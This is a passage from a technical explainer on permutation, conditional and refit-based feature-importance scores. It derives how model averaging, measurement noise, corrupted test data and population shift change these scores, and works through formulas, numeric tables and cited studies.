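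Shuffling a feature and refitting the forest can make the feature look important even if it contains nothing new, probably because a correlated copy of other features can still help an imperfect forest. When a split cannot choose the original feature, for example, it can choose the copy instead. Shuffling makes the copy useless, so the refitted forest performs worse. This shows that the forest benefits from the copies, but not that they contain new information about the outcome. Dropping the copies causes the same problem. Replacing a copy with a conditional draw avoids it, because the draw has the same relation to the original features and so helps the forest just as much. Hooker and colleagues therefore call condition-and-refit "essentially the gold standard", but it requires both a sampler and a new model.

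### Averaging models before scoring

Refit scores compare two trained models, and each has its own errors. Let $\mathcal E$ be the excess risk of the full model, meaning its expected loss minus the lowest possible loss, and let $\mathcal E^{-j}$ be the excess risk of the model without feature $j$, relative to the best model without it. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* shows that

$$\text{estimated score}-\text{true score}=\mathcal E^{-j}-\mathcal E+O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

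where the last term is test-set noise that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the true score is 0.19 and the excess risks are 0.05 without the feature and 0.30 with it, the estimate is about $-0.06$. A larger test set won't fix this. Flexible models often improve slowly with more data, so their excess risk can be the largest source of error.

Training several models helps. The analyst can then either score each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and score the combined model. Under squared loss, if the models disagree, the combined model always has a lower excess risk than the average of their individual excess risks. Averaging the scores does not provide this reduction.

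The two near-optimal models from the extrapolation example, $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, both have an excess risk of 0.05. If the refitted model is $1.9x_2$, each gives $X_1$ a drop-and-refit score of 0.14, so averaging the scores also gives 0.14. Averaging the models gives $x_1+x_2$, which has the correct score of 0.19. For CFI, both kinds of averaging give 0.38, because CFI evaluates the same model twice on equally realistic rows and most of the excess risk cancels.

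The paper extends this argument to PFI under the assumption that the data cover the whole feature space. The argument can fail when features are strongly dependent. Each of the two models has a squared error of 0.05 on real rows but 0.5 on shuffled ones, so the errors do not cancel. Their PFI scores average 2.45, whereas the averaged model has the correct PFI of 2.

For $B$ models whose predictions have pairwise correlation $r$, the paper derives that combining them multiplies the error of the averaged score by

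$$r+\frac{1-r}{B}.$$

Averaging ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error by 45%. But the derivation leaves out the models' squared bias, which averaging cannot reduce, so the formula overstates the reduction if the full and reduced models have different biases.

The experiments support the general advice. On three standard simulated problems with 20 features and 512 rows, scoring a combined neural network gave smaller errors than averaging the individual networks' scores, and it separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging sometimes gave less variable scores, but they were further from the true values on average. The two strategies hardly differed for CFI.

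The paper also applied both strategies to data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted-tree models predicted body mass index from 50 blood proteins, selected from 2,922. The combined model had an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. Its scores for IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, were clearer than the averaged scores, which were hard to distinguish from zero. These results are encouraging but weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true scores. The ten models also used widely varying settings, so some were probably poor, which favors combining them.

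### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models make refitting simpler. Such a model, pretrained on many tables, predicts new rows from a table of labeled examples without changing its weights. To "refit" it without a feature, the analyst deletes that feature's column from the examples and from the rows to predict.

In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested whether tabular foundation models give accurate importance scores. They compared two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and the elastic net, a penalized linear regression. Their 48 simulated designs had 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 features, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features. Some pairs affected the outcome only through their average, while in others only one feature affected the outcome and the other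 was a proxy for it. They calculated the true scores exactly and repeated each design 50 times.

The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true drop-and-refit scores, leaving out features unrelated to everything else. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| How the outcome depends on the features | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
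| Linearly | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.881 to 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Only through positive values | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.892 to 0.905 | 0.914 |
| Through squares, sines and absolute values | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743 to 0.779 | 0.210 |
| Through products of features | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.651 to 0.710 | −0.079 |

The foundation models ordered the features better than the boosted trees in every row of the table, though only slightly in the second. They also predicted better, as expected from the excess-risk formula. But the models that predicted better did not always rank the relevant features higher. In the design with products, 1,000 observations, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, about 67% of the features that TabPFN-3 ranked highest were relevant, compared with 57% for TabICLv2 and an average of 75% for the boosted trees.

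Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once, on all the features, and reused those settings for every refit. Poorly tuned reduced models have a higher excess risk, which inflates the importance scores, so some of the trees' disadvantage may come from reusing the settings. All the features were normally distributed. The study is good evidence that foundation models are at least competitive for this task, but it doesn't show how well they would do on tables with categorical features or missing values.

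### The deployed model or the data?

The main objection to refitting is that it describes the data and the learning procedure, not the model in use. The models $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ have the same drop-and-refit score for $X_1$, but their PFI scores are 4.35 and 0.55. If a faulty sensor started sending unrelated values of $X_1$, the first model's error would increase far more than the second's, and we couldn't predict this difference from their drop-and-refit scores.

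Hooker and colleagues accept this limit because they, like many analysts, are interested in the relationship that the model estimates rather than in auditing one model. A clinic deciding whether to stop paying for a test would train a new model without it, so the drop-and-refit score measures the accuracy the clinic would lose.

Refitting doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on an applicant's postcode. If another column nearly duplicates the postcode, removing the postcode and refitting will barely change the model's performance, however heavily the deployed model uses it, so the regulator has to test the deployed model itself.

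## How noise and shuffled values in the test data move the scores

Corrupting the test data changes both losses in an importance score, so the score can rise, fall or stay the same. Under squared loss, if the model is linear in the feature being studied, a single covariance determines which of these happens. The same algebra explains why some conditional scores become negative.

### Two covariance formulas

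Suppose the model is $f(x)=b\,x_j+g(x_{-j})$, where $b$ is the feature's coefficient and $g$ can be any function of the other features. Define the partial residual $R_j=Y-g(X_{-j})$, which is the outcome minus the rest of the prediction. The model's error is $R_j-bX_j$ before the replacement and $R_j-b\tilde X_j$ after it. Subtracting the expected squares gives

$$\mathrm{FI}_j=2b\big(\mathbb E[R_jX_j]-\mathbb E[R_j\tilde X_j]\big)+b^2\big(\mathbb E[\tilde X_j^2]-\mathbb E[X_j^2]\big).$$

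Shuffling keeps the column's values, so the second bracket is zero. It also makes $\tilde X_j$ independent of $R_j$, so $\mathbb E[R_j\tilde X_j]$ is the product of the two means, and

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=2b\,\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,R_j).$$

For CFI, suppose that the sampler matches the test data. The second bracket is again zero, and $\tilde X_j$ is independent of $R_j$ once the other features are known. Since $g(X_{-j})$ is then a constant, it drops out of the covariance:

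$$\mathrm{CFI}_j=2b\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,R_j\mid X_{-j})\big]=2b\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,Y\mid X_{-j})\big].$$

On clean data from the running example, $R_1=X_1+\varepsilon$, and the formulas return the familiar 2 and 0.38.

All these averages use the test data as recorded, including any errors, and do not require the model to be correct. Gregorutti and colleagues prove a formula of the first kind for additive models, but only when the model is the true regression function. Corruption breaks that assumption because the regression function for the recorded feature values generally differs from the one for the true values.

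The PFI formula is also exact in a finite test set if the analyst pairs every row with every other row, as Fisher and colleagues do, and computes the sample covariance with divisor $n-1$. For a linear model, the analyst can therefore compute PFI from the formula without shuffling any values.

### Noise in one column

Suppose a poor sensor adds noise $U$ to $X_1$ in the test set only. The noise has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent of everything else. The covariance of $X_1+U$ with $R_1=X_1+\varepsilon$ is still 1, so PFI stays at 2. Both losses grow by 1, the baseline from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+1$ and the shuffled loss from $\sigma^2+2$ to $\sigma^2+3$.

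The ratio of the losses does fall. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, it goes from $2.1/0.1=21$ to $3.1/1.1\approx2.8$. An analyst who tracks ratios would conclude that the model now relies on $X_1$ far less, although the model is the same. The drop in $R^2$ stays at $2/3.9\approx0.51$ because it equals PFI divided by the variance of the outcome. With 1,000 test rows, normally distributed noise raises the standard error of PFI from about 0.09 to 0.11.

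The CFI of $X_1$ also stays at 0.38 if the sampler matches the noisy data. Noise in $X_1$ is unrelated to the outcome, so it adds nothing to the conditional covariance.

Now put the same noise on $X_2$ instead. The partial residual for $X_1$ becomes $X_1+\varepsilon-U$, whose covariance with $X_1$ is still 1, so the PFI of $X_1$ remains 2. But its CFI jumps. Write $Z_2=X_2+U$ for the recorded column. For normally distributed variables,

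$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,Y\mid Z_2)=\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,Y)-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,Z_2)\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_2)}=1.9-\frac{0.9\times1.9}{2}=1.045,$$

so CFI rises from 0.38 to 2.09. The noisy column reveals much less about $X_1$ than the clean one did. It also reveals less about the true $X_2$, which $X_1$ can now help to predict.

Even a little noise matters when features are strongly correlated. With correlation $c$ and noise variance $v$ on $X_2$, the CFI of $X_1$ is

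$$\frac{2(1+c)(1+v-c)}{1+v}.$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, noise with a variance of 0.1 raises a feature's conditional score from 0.38 to 0.69. At a correlation of 0.99, a variance of only 0.01 nearly doubles the score, from 0.040 to 0.079. A feature's conditional score can therefore depend on how accurately a different feature was measured.

### Noise that two columns share

PFI is stable in these examples because the noise is independent. If a fault adds the *same* disturbance to both columns, the covariance becomes

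$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1+U,\;X_1+\varepsilon-U)=1-v,$$

and PFI falls to $2(1-v)$. It is zero at a noise variance of 1 and negative beyond that. CFI falls too, to $0.38/(1+v)$, but never below zero.

A model trained on data with shared noise can learn to exploit it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a case with two classes, coded as $-1$ and 1. The first feature is the class plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The second feature is independent of the class, but the best linear rule still uses it, with weight $-\alpha cs_1/s_2$, to subtract some of the noise from the first, which has weight $\alpha$. Such a feature is called a suppressor. They derive its PFI under squared loss as $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, and the covariance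 formula gives the same result:

$$2\Big(-\alpha c\frac{s_1}{s_2}\Big)\big(-\alpha c\,s_1s_2\big)=2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2.$$

The suppressor scores 0.51 and the informative feature scores 1.91 when the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 (as in one of their illustrations), the weights are scaled to unit length, and the correlation is 0.8.

Wilming and colleagues treat this positive score as a fault because they define an important feature as one associated with the outcome. The score is correct as a measure of what the model uses, but it depends on how the two noises are correlated in the test set. For the same model, the suppressor's PFI is zero if the noises are independent and $-0.51$ if their correlation is $-0.8$.

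### Shuffled, missing and rescaled values

Suppose a faulty join has assigned the values of $X_2$ to the wrong rows throughout the test set. The recorded column $X_2'$ is then unrelated to the outcome and to $X_1$, so both scores of $X_2$ are zero. These scores are correct for these data, but they do not measure how much a correct column would improve the model's predictions.

Both scores of $X_1$ rise to 3.8. The partial residual for $X_1$ is now $X_1+X_2+\varepsilon-X_2'$, and its covariance with $X_1$ is $1+0.9=1.9$. The 0.9 comes from the $X_2$ term, which cancels on clean data because the true $X_2$ is subtracted. CFI equals PFI because the shuffled $X_2'$ contains no information about $X_1$.

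If the join scrambled only a random fraction $p$ of the rows, the covariance between $X_1$ and the recorded column is $0.9(1-p)$. The PFI of $X_1$ is therefore

$$2\big(1.9-0.9(1-p)\big)=2(1+0.9p).$$

Its CFI with a matched sampler is $3.8-3.42(1-p)^2$, which at first grows much faster than PFI. Scrambling 10% of the rows raises PFI from 2 to 2.18 but CFI from 0.38 to 1.03.

Other kinds of corruption change the scores in different ways. van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, define five corruptions with a severity $s$ between 0 and 1. They used them to test models' accuracy and uncertainty estimates, not importance scores. The scores in the table come from the covariance formula, with each corruption applied to $X_2$ alone.

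| Corruption of $X_2$ | Baseline loss | PFI of $X_1$ | PFI of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\sigma^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Normal noise with standard deviation $s$ | $\sigma^2+s^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Outliers: add or subtract 3 with probability $s$ | $\sigma^2+9s$ | 2 | 2 |
| Set to zero with probability $s$ | $\sigma^2+s$ | $2+1.8s$ | $2-2s$ |
| Take another row's value with probability $s$ | $\sigma^2+2s$ | $2+1.8s$ | $2-2s$ |
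| Multiply by $1+s$ | $\sigma^2+s^2$ | $2-1.8s$ | $2+2s$ |

Rescaling is the only corruption in the table that raises the damaged feature's own score. Recording $X_2$ in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every value ten times too large, which raises the PFI of $X_2$ to 20 and lowers that of $X_1$ to $-14.2$. The baseline loss also grows by 81, which should alert anyone who checks it. A constant offset changes no covariance, so PFI stays at 2 however large the offset is.

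A stable PFI is poor evidence that the test data are clean, because the effects of damage to several columns can cancel out. If each value of $X_1$ and of $X_2$ independently has a 10% chance of coming from another row, PFI is 1.96 for both features, almost the same as on clean data. But the baseline loss grows from 0.1 to about 0.52 when $\sigma^2=0.1$.

### Negative scores from a sampler fitted on clean data

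Molnar and colleagues recommend fitting the sampler on the training data. If only the test data are corrupted, that sampler no longer matches the test data, so the CFI formula fails and the analyst has to go back to the expression with two brackets.

For a noisy $X_1$, the sampler's draws have the clean variance of 1, whereas the recorded values have a variance of $1+v$. The second bracket is therefore $-v$, and the score of $X_1$ is

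$$0.38-v.$$

It is negative once the noise variance exceeds 0.38, and at a variance of 1 it is $-0.62$.

A shuffled $X_2$ also gets a negative score, but for a different reason. Its values still have the right spread, so the second bracket is zero. The sampler predicts $X_2$ from an intact $X_1$, so its draw is related to the partial residual $X_2+\varepsilon$, while the recorded value is not. The average product of the draw and the residual is $0.9^2=0.81$, so the score is $2(0-0.81)=-1.62$. If only a fraction $p$ of the rows is shuffled, the score is $0.38-2p$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds 0.19.

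In both cases the model predicts better with invented values than with the recorded ones. The negative score is a useful warning about the column, but an analyst would be wrong to read it as "unimportant" and drop the feature from the model.

The same mismatch can push the *other* feature's score too high. The table compares the two kinds of sampler.

| Test data | $X_1$, matched sampler | $X_1$, clean-data sampler | $X_2$, matched sampler | $X_2$, clean-data sampler |
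|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Noise of variance 1 on $X_2$ | 2.09 | 2.99 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 10% of $X_2$ shuffled | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| All of $X_2$ shuffled | 3.8 | 5.6 | 0 | −1.62 |

When all of $X_2$ is shuffled, the clean-data sampler generates values of $X_1$ that fit the wrong $X_2$. The error in $X_2$ then affects the prediction both directly and through the generated $X_1$, which raises the score to 5.6.

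Fitting the sampler on the corrupted test data removes the negative scores, but the matched score of 2.09 measures what $X_1$ adds to a noisy $X_2$. Recovering the clean score of 0.38 from it requires knowing how much noise there is.

PFI has the same weakness if the analyst draws replacement values from the training data instead of shuffling the test column. In that case, the score for a noisy $X_1$ is $2-v$.

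### Accuracy and absolute error

Independent noise leaves PFI exactly unchanged only under squared loss. Suppose we change the running example to predict whether $Y$ is positive, the model predicts yes when $x_1+x_2$ is positive, and the importance score is the drop in accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ be normal with variance 0.1. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $r$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, which gives the accuracies below.

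| Test data | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling $X_1$ | PFI of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.949 | 0.738 | 0.211 |
| Noise of variance 1 on either feature | 0.841 | 0.687 | 0.154 |
| All of $X_2$ shuffled | 0.738 | 0.500 | 0.238 |

With accuracy as the metric, noise lowers the score by about a quarter, whichever of the two columns has it. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls. Noise turns many correct predictions into wrong ones, but it does less further harm after shuffling because more predictions are already wrong. Accuracy also limits how far a score can rise. Shuffling $X_2$ raises the PFI of $X_1$ by 90% under squared loss but by only 13% under accuracy.

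Absolute error behaves similarly. With the same $\varepsilon$, the PFI of $X_1$ in the regression task is 0.90 on clean data and 0.57 with noise of variance 1. A claim about whether noise changed a feature's importance is therefore incomplete unless it names the loss.

### Nonlinear models

If the feature enters the model through a curve $h(x_j)$ instead of a straight line, and the rest of the prediction does not involve it, then $h(X_j)$ takes the place of $bX_j$ and PFI is $2\operatorname{Cov}(h(X_j),R_j)$. Noise can now move the score in either direction. Let $X$ be standard normal, let $Y=h(X)+\varepsilon$, let the model equal $h$, and add noise of variance 1 to the test column:

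- If $h$ is a step from $-1$ to 1 at zero, PFI falls from 2 to 1.
- If $h(x)=x^2$, PFI stays at 4.
- If $h(x)=x^3$, PFI rises from 30 to 48.

Trees consist of steps, so the first case is the closest to a forest. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) also found that noise lowered the importance of both relevant features in an "exclusive or" problem, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. But that experiment used other importance methods and trained its decision trees on the noisy data, so its results mix the effect on the model with the effect on the score. The effect on the score alone can be calculated for a perfect model. If a random tenth of one feature's values are flipped in the test data, the model's accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9. Shuffling either feature still reduces accuracy to 0.5, so both features' scores fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

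With interactions, the CFI formula keeps a simple form. For any model under squared loss, if the sampler matches the test data,

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j=2\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f(X)\mid X_{-j})\big].$$

The squared predictions cancel in CPI because conditional replacement preserves the joint distribution of the features, and therefore the distribution of the predictions. Shuffling changes the joint distribution when features are dependent, which adds $\mathbb E[f(\tilde X)^2]-\mathbb E[f(X)^2]$ to PFI. This term can be large for a model that extrapolates badly.

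Corruption can hide that problem. If all of $X_2$ is already shuffled in the test set, $X_1$ and the recorded $X_2$ are unrelated, so shuffling $X_1$ creates no new kind of row. The extra squared error from extrapolation is in the loss both before and after $X_1$ is shuffled, and it cancels when PFI takes the difference. Part of the inflation that Borgonovo and colleagues saw in a forest's PFI would therefore disappear on the corrupted data. The score would still depend on how much the forest's predictions change with $X_1$ in rows unlike its training data.

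### Errors in the outcome

Independent noise in the recorded outcome leaves both formulas unchanged, since it is uncorrelated with every feature. Like noise in $X_1$, it raises the baseline loss and lowers the ratio. It also increases the outcome's variance, which makes the drop in $R^2$ smaller. Noise with variance 1 reduces that drop from 0.51 to $2/4.9\approx0.41$.

Shuffled outcomes have a stranger effect. If a random fraction $p$ of the test rows has another row's outcome, then in the running example

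$$\mathrm{PFI}_1=2-3.8p,\qquad \mathrm{CFI}_1=0.38(1-p).$$

Shuffling every outcome removes any relation between the features and the recorded outcome. CFI is then zero, but PFI is $-1.8$. When predictions are unrelated to the outcome, their variance only adds to the error. Shuffling $X_1$ lowers this variance from 3.8 to 2 because the two features are no longer correlated. An analyst who shuffles the outcomes to measure PFI without any signal should therefore not expect zero.

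If each label in a two-class problem is flipped with probability $q$, independently of everything else, an accuracy of $a$ becomes $q+(1-2q)a$. Every accuracy-based PFI and CFI score is then multiplied by $1-2q$, provided the replacement values stay the same. A flip rate of 10% therefore reduces all scores by a fifth and keeps their order. This holds for any model, but not when labeling errors are more common for some kinds of case than for others.

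### A bound for small noise

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove a more general result about small noise. Assume that the loss is bounded. Assume also that the model is Lipschitz, meaning that its prediction changes by at most $L_f$ times the distance between two inputs, and that the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ times the change in the prediction. A perturbation $\delta$ of one row then changes its loss by a limited amount:

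$$\big|L(y,f(x+\delta))-L(y,f(x))\big|\le L_\ell L_f\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

They conclude that permutation importance changes continuously with the noise, so the change shrinks to zero as the noise does. The score is a difference between two average losses, so noise that is independent across columns can change it by at most $2L_\ell L_f$ times the average size of the noise.

The bound can be very loose. For absolute error in the running example, noise on $X_1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average size of 0.08, so the score can move by at most 0.16. The actual change is about 0.01. (Absolute error is unbounded, but capping it at a very high value would satisfy the proposition and hardly alter these numbers.)

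The proposition does not cover squared loss, because it has no upper limit, or single trees and forests, because their predictions jump at every split. The average scores of trees and forests usually still change gradually, since slight noise changes the predictions only for the few rows close to a split. The proposition also does not cover CFI, and continuity would not rule out large changes there, since even slight noise on a strongly correlated feature can nearly double the score.

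Sengupta and colleagues also measured how far explanations drift under Gaussian noise. On data sets of brain signals, human activity and electricity demand, permutation importance drifted by about 0.996. A drift of 0 means no change, and random scores drifted by 6 to 33. Drift is defined for individual inputs, so these results do not show how much an average over a test set would move.

### Does clean-data importance predict the damage?

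Fisher and colleagues suggest that importance scores can identify the features that need precise measurement. This works well in a linear model. If $X_j$ has coefficient $b$, noise of variance $v$ in $X_j$ adds $b^2v$ to the loss, and if the model is the true regression function, the feature's clean PFI is $2b^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$. Dividing PFI by twice the feature's variance therefore gives the increase in loss per unit of noise variance. Scrambling a random fraction $p$ of a column raises the loss by $p$ times the clean PFI, for any model and any loss that averages over rows.

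Sometimes a feature disappears altogether, for example because a sensor fails, and the user fills the column with its mean. For a model linear in that feature, the loss then rises by

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j-b^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j).$$

If the model is the true regression function, this is half the PFI, or 1 in the running example. Filling the column with a prediction from the other features raises the loss by only half the CFI, or 0.19. So the way the user fills the column determines which clean-data score is the better guide.

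The formula also shows that replacing a feature with its mean can lower the loss even if the feature's PFI is positive. For example, an independent feature with variance 1, a true coefficient of 0.1 and a fitted coefficient of 0.3 has a PFI of 0.06, but replacing it with its mean changes the loss by $0.06-0.09=-0.03$.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, tested the loss of features on a larger scale, with 12 data sets and 24 models ranging from boosted trees to large language models. They replaced the removed features in the test data with the training mean for numerical columns and the most frequent value for categorical ones. Removing a feature strongly correlated with the outcome reduced performance more than removing a weakly correlated one, which sometimes improved performance. When they removed several features at once, the decline in performance correlated at 0.74 with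 the sum of those features' correlations with the outcome.

This supports the idea that importance predicts damage, but not specifically for PFI, because Cheng and colleagues measured importance by Pearson correlation with the outcome. They justified this choice by comparing its ranking with those from rank correlation, mutual information and SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between rankings, was between 0.49 and 0.61. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that two rankings order three-quarters of pairs the same way, so the choice of measure could matter. For example, a model equal to the true function would predict just as well without a mere proxy such as $X_4$ in Strobl and colleagues' simulation, however strongly that proxy correlates with the outcome.

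Part of the relation behind the 0.74 figure may also reflect only the number of missing features, because the sum of correlations grows with every feature removed and the damage usually does too. Sums can also misstate the joint effect of dependent features. In the running example, filling either column with its mean raises the error by 1, but filling both raises it by 3.8, more than the sum of 2.

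A feature's correlation with the outcome is also the same for every model, so it can't explain why some models are damaged more than others. With all features replaced in the regression tasks, the typical error (root mean squared error) rose by an average of 140% for LightGBM and 167% for CatBoost, two kinds of boosted trees. For TabTransformer, a neural network, it rose by 0.6%. This small rise doesn't show useful robustness, because TabTransformer ranked 19th of 20 models on the intact data and its predictions were hardly better with the features than without them. PFI would be low for a model that uses its inputs so little, so it should predict such differences better than a correlation can. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, which would require computing each model's PFI on clean data and comparing it with the same model's loss after the feature disappears.

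## How a change in the test population moves the scores

An importance score depends on the population as well as the model, so it can change when the population changes, even if the model is the same and the data are clean. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) describes PFI as a comparison between the target population and the artificial one that shuffling creates. The covariance formulas derived for corrupted test data also apply here, because they don't require the model to be correct. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use a conditional sampler that matches the test population.

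### When only the features change

Under covariate shift, the model in the running example stays correct, so its baseline loss stays at $\sigma^2$ in every row of this table.

| Test population | PFI of $X_1$ | PFI of $X_2$ | CFI of $X_1$ | CFI of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mean of $X_1$ higher by 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of $X_1$ doubled | 8 | 2 | 1.52 | 0.38 |
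| Both standard deviations doubled | 8 | 8 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Changing the mean does not affect the scores because covariances do not depend on it. Doubling the standard deviation of $X_1$ while keeping the correlation at 0.9 quadruples its variance and conditional variance, and therefore both of its scores. The scores of $X_2$ stay the same when measured as differences in squared loss, but with $\sigma^2=0.1$, the drop in $R^2$ from shuffling $X_2$ falls from 0.51 to 0.23 because the outcome varies more.

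The rescaling error described earlier raises the baseline loss, but a real doubling of the feature doesn't, because the outcome moves with the feature.

As shown earlier, a lower correlation raises CFI but not PFI. A sampler fitted on the old population misses part of this increase. If it assumes a correlation of $s$ and the true correlation is $c$, the score is

$$2(1-cs).$$

With $c=0.5$ and $s=0.9$, the score is 1.1 instead of 1.5. If the correlation instead rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the old sampler again gives 1.1, but the correct score is 0.38.

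PFI is this stable only because the model is exactly right. For the near-optimal model $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$, the PFI for $X_1$ falls from 4.35 to 3.75 when the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The model's excess loss grows from 0.05 to 0.25 because the new population contains more rows in which the two features differ.

### When the outcome responds differently

Concept shift makes a correct model wrong. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic: respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospitalization after the Omicron variant appeared. A model trained before Omicron would still give respiratory failure its old weight.

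Suppose the true coefficient of $X_1$ in the running example changes from 1 to $a$, while the model still uses 1. The formulas then give

$$\mathrm{PFI}_1=2a,\qquad \mathrm{PFI}_2=0.2+1.8a,\qquad \mathrm{CFI}_1=0.38a,\qquad \mathrm{CFI}_2=0.38.$$

| True coefficient of $X_1$ | Baseline loss | PFI of $X_1$ | PFI of $X_2$ | CFI of $X_1$ | CFI of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\sigma^2+1$ | 4 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
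| 1 (no shift) | $\sigma^2$ | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | $\sigma^2+0.25$ | 1 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0 | $\sigma^2+1$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | $\sigma^2+2.25$ | −1 | −0.7 | −0.19 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the model's error is $-1.5X_1+\varepsilon$, so the baseline loss is $\sigma^2+2.25$. Shuffling $X_1$ changes the error to $-0.5X_1-\tilde X_1+\varepsilon$ and the loss to $\sigma^2+0.25+1$, which is 1 lower than the baseline.

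The PFI of $X_2$ is also negative, even though the effect of $X_2$ on the outcome hasn't changed. When $X_1$ is high, the model's predictions are now too high. $X_2$ is usually high in the same rows and pushes the prediction up further, so replacing it with a typical value partly cancels the error. CFI holds $X_1$ fixed while it replaces $X_2$, so the wrong coefficient of $X_1$ doesn't affect the comparison. CFI therefore identifies the feature whose effect changed, at least in this linear example.

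A negative score also doesn't mean that the feature's overall association with the outcome has reversed. In the form that Fisher and colleagues give for a linear model with coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$, the PFI formula is

$$\mathrm{PFI}_1=2b_1\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,X_1)-b_2\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\big].$$

With $a=-0.5$, the first covariance is $-0.5+0.9=0.4$, which is still positive because $X_1$ tends to be high when $X_2$ is high. The score is negative because $X_2$ contributes 0.9 to the prediction's covariance with $X_1$, which leaves $0.4-0.9=-0.5$.

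Some concept shifts change neither score. If every outcome rises by 3, the baseline loss grows by 9 and all four scores stay the same. If the outcome gains an extra term $X_1^2$, the baseline loss grows by 3. The scores again stay the same, because this term is uncorrelated with both features when they are normally distributed with mean zero.

### What a negative score means, and when it is real

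A negative PFI means that the model predicts better with random values of the feature than with its true values. In the example, the model has learned the wrong sign for the new population. The best response is to correct the coefficient of $X_1$, which brings the loss back to $\sigma^2$. Replacing all values of $X_2$ with their mean because its PFI is negative would also lower the loss, from $\sigma^2+2.25$ to $\sigma^2+0.55$, but would discard a feature that still works.

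Replacing a feature with its mean can lower the loss even if the feature's PFI is positive. For $X_1$, this happens once $a$ falls below 0.5.

An estimated score can also be negative by chance. If the model gives a small weight to a feature that is unrelated to everything else, the true score is zero, and about half of all test sets will give a negative estimate.

The analyst needs a negative score's standard error across test rows to judge whether the score is more than sampling noise. The table gives this standard error for $a=-0.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, assuming normal features, a perfect sampler and enough replacement draws that they add no noise.

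| Score of $X_1$ | Standard error, 100 test rows | Standard error, 1,000 test rows |
|---|---|---|
| PFI of −1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| CFI of −0.19 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

With 100 test rows, PFI is more than six standard errors below zero, but CFI is only about 1.4 standard errors below. An analyst with a test set that small could be confident that PFI is negative, but not that CFI is.

Most of this uncertainty does not show up in the variation between shuffles. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the choice of test rows added more variance to PFI than the choice of shuffles. In the example with 1,000 rows, an analyst who counts only the variation between shuffles gets a standard error of 0.007 for the average of 30 shuffles, but the true standard error is about seven times larger.

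The Watson–Wright test detects only conditional scores above zero, so a strongly negative score gives a p-value near 1, as an unremarkable score also can. Detecting that a feature harms predictions requires a two-sided test or a one-sided test for scores below zero. Burk and colleagues also offer a corrected t-test that compares losses over repeated splits of the data, and they cite a recommendation to use 25 splits with 90% of the rows for training. This test evaluates the learning algorithm, since each split trains a new model. For a fixed model in a new population, the relevant evidence is its row-by-row losses in that population.

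### A correct model with no importance

Suppose a model predicts ice on a road exactly when the temperature is below 0 °C, and suppose this rule is always right. If a fraction $q$ of the test days are freezing, shuffling the temperature changes the prediction only when a freezing day receives a value from a warmer day, or the reverse. Whether the loss is squared error or the share of wrong predictions,

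$$\mathrm{PFI}=2q(1-q).$$

The PFI score is 0.5 when half the days are freezing, 0.18 when a tenth are, and zero in July, when none are. CFI is also zero in July because any matched replacement value is above freezing too. Temperature is still the model's only input, and the model's accuracy has not changed.

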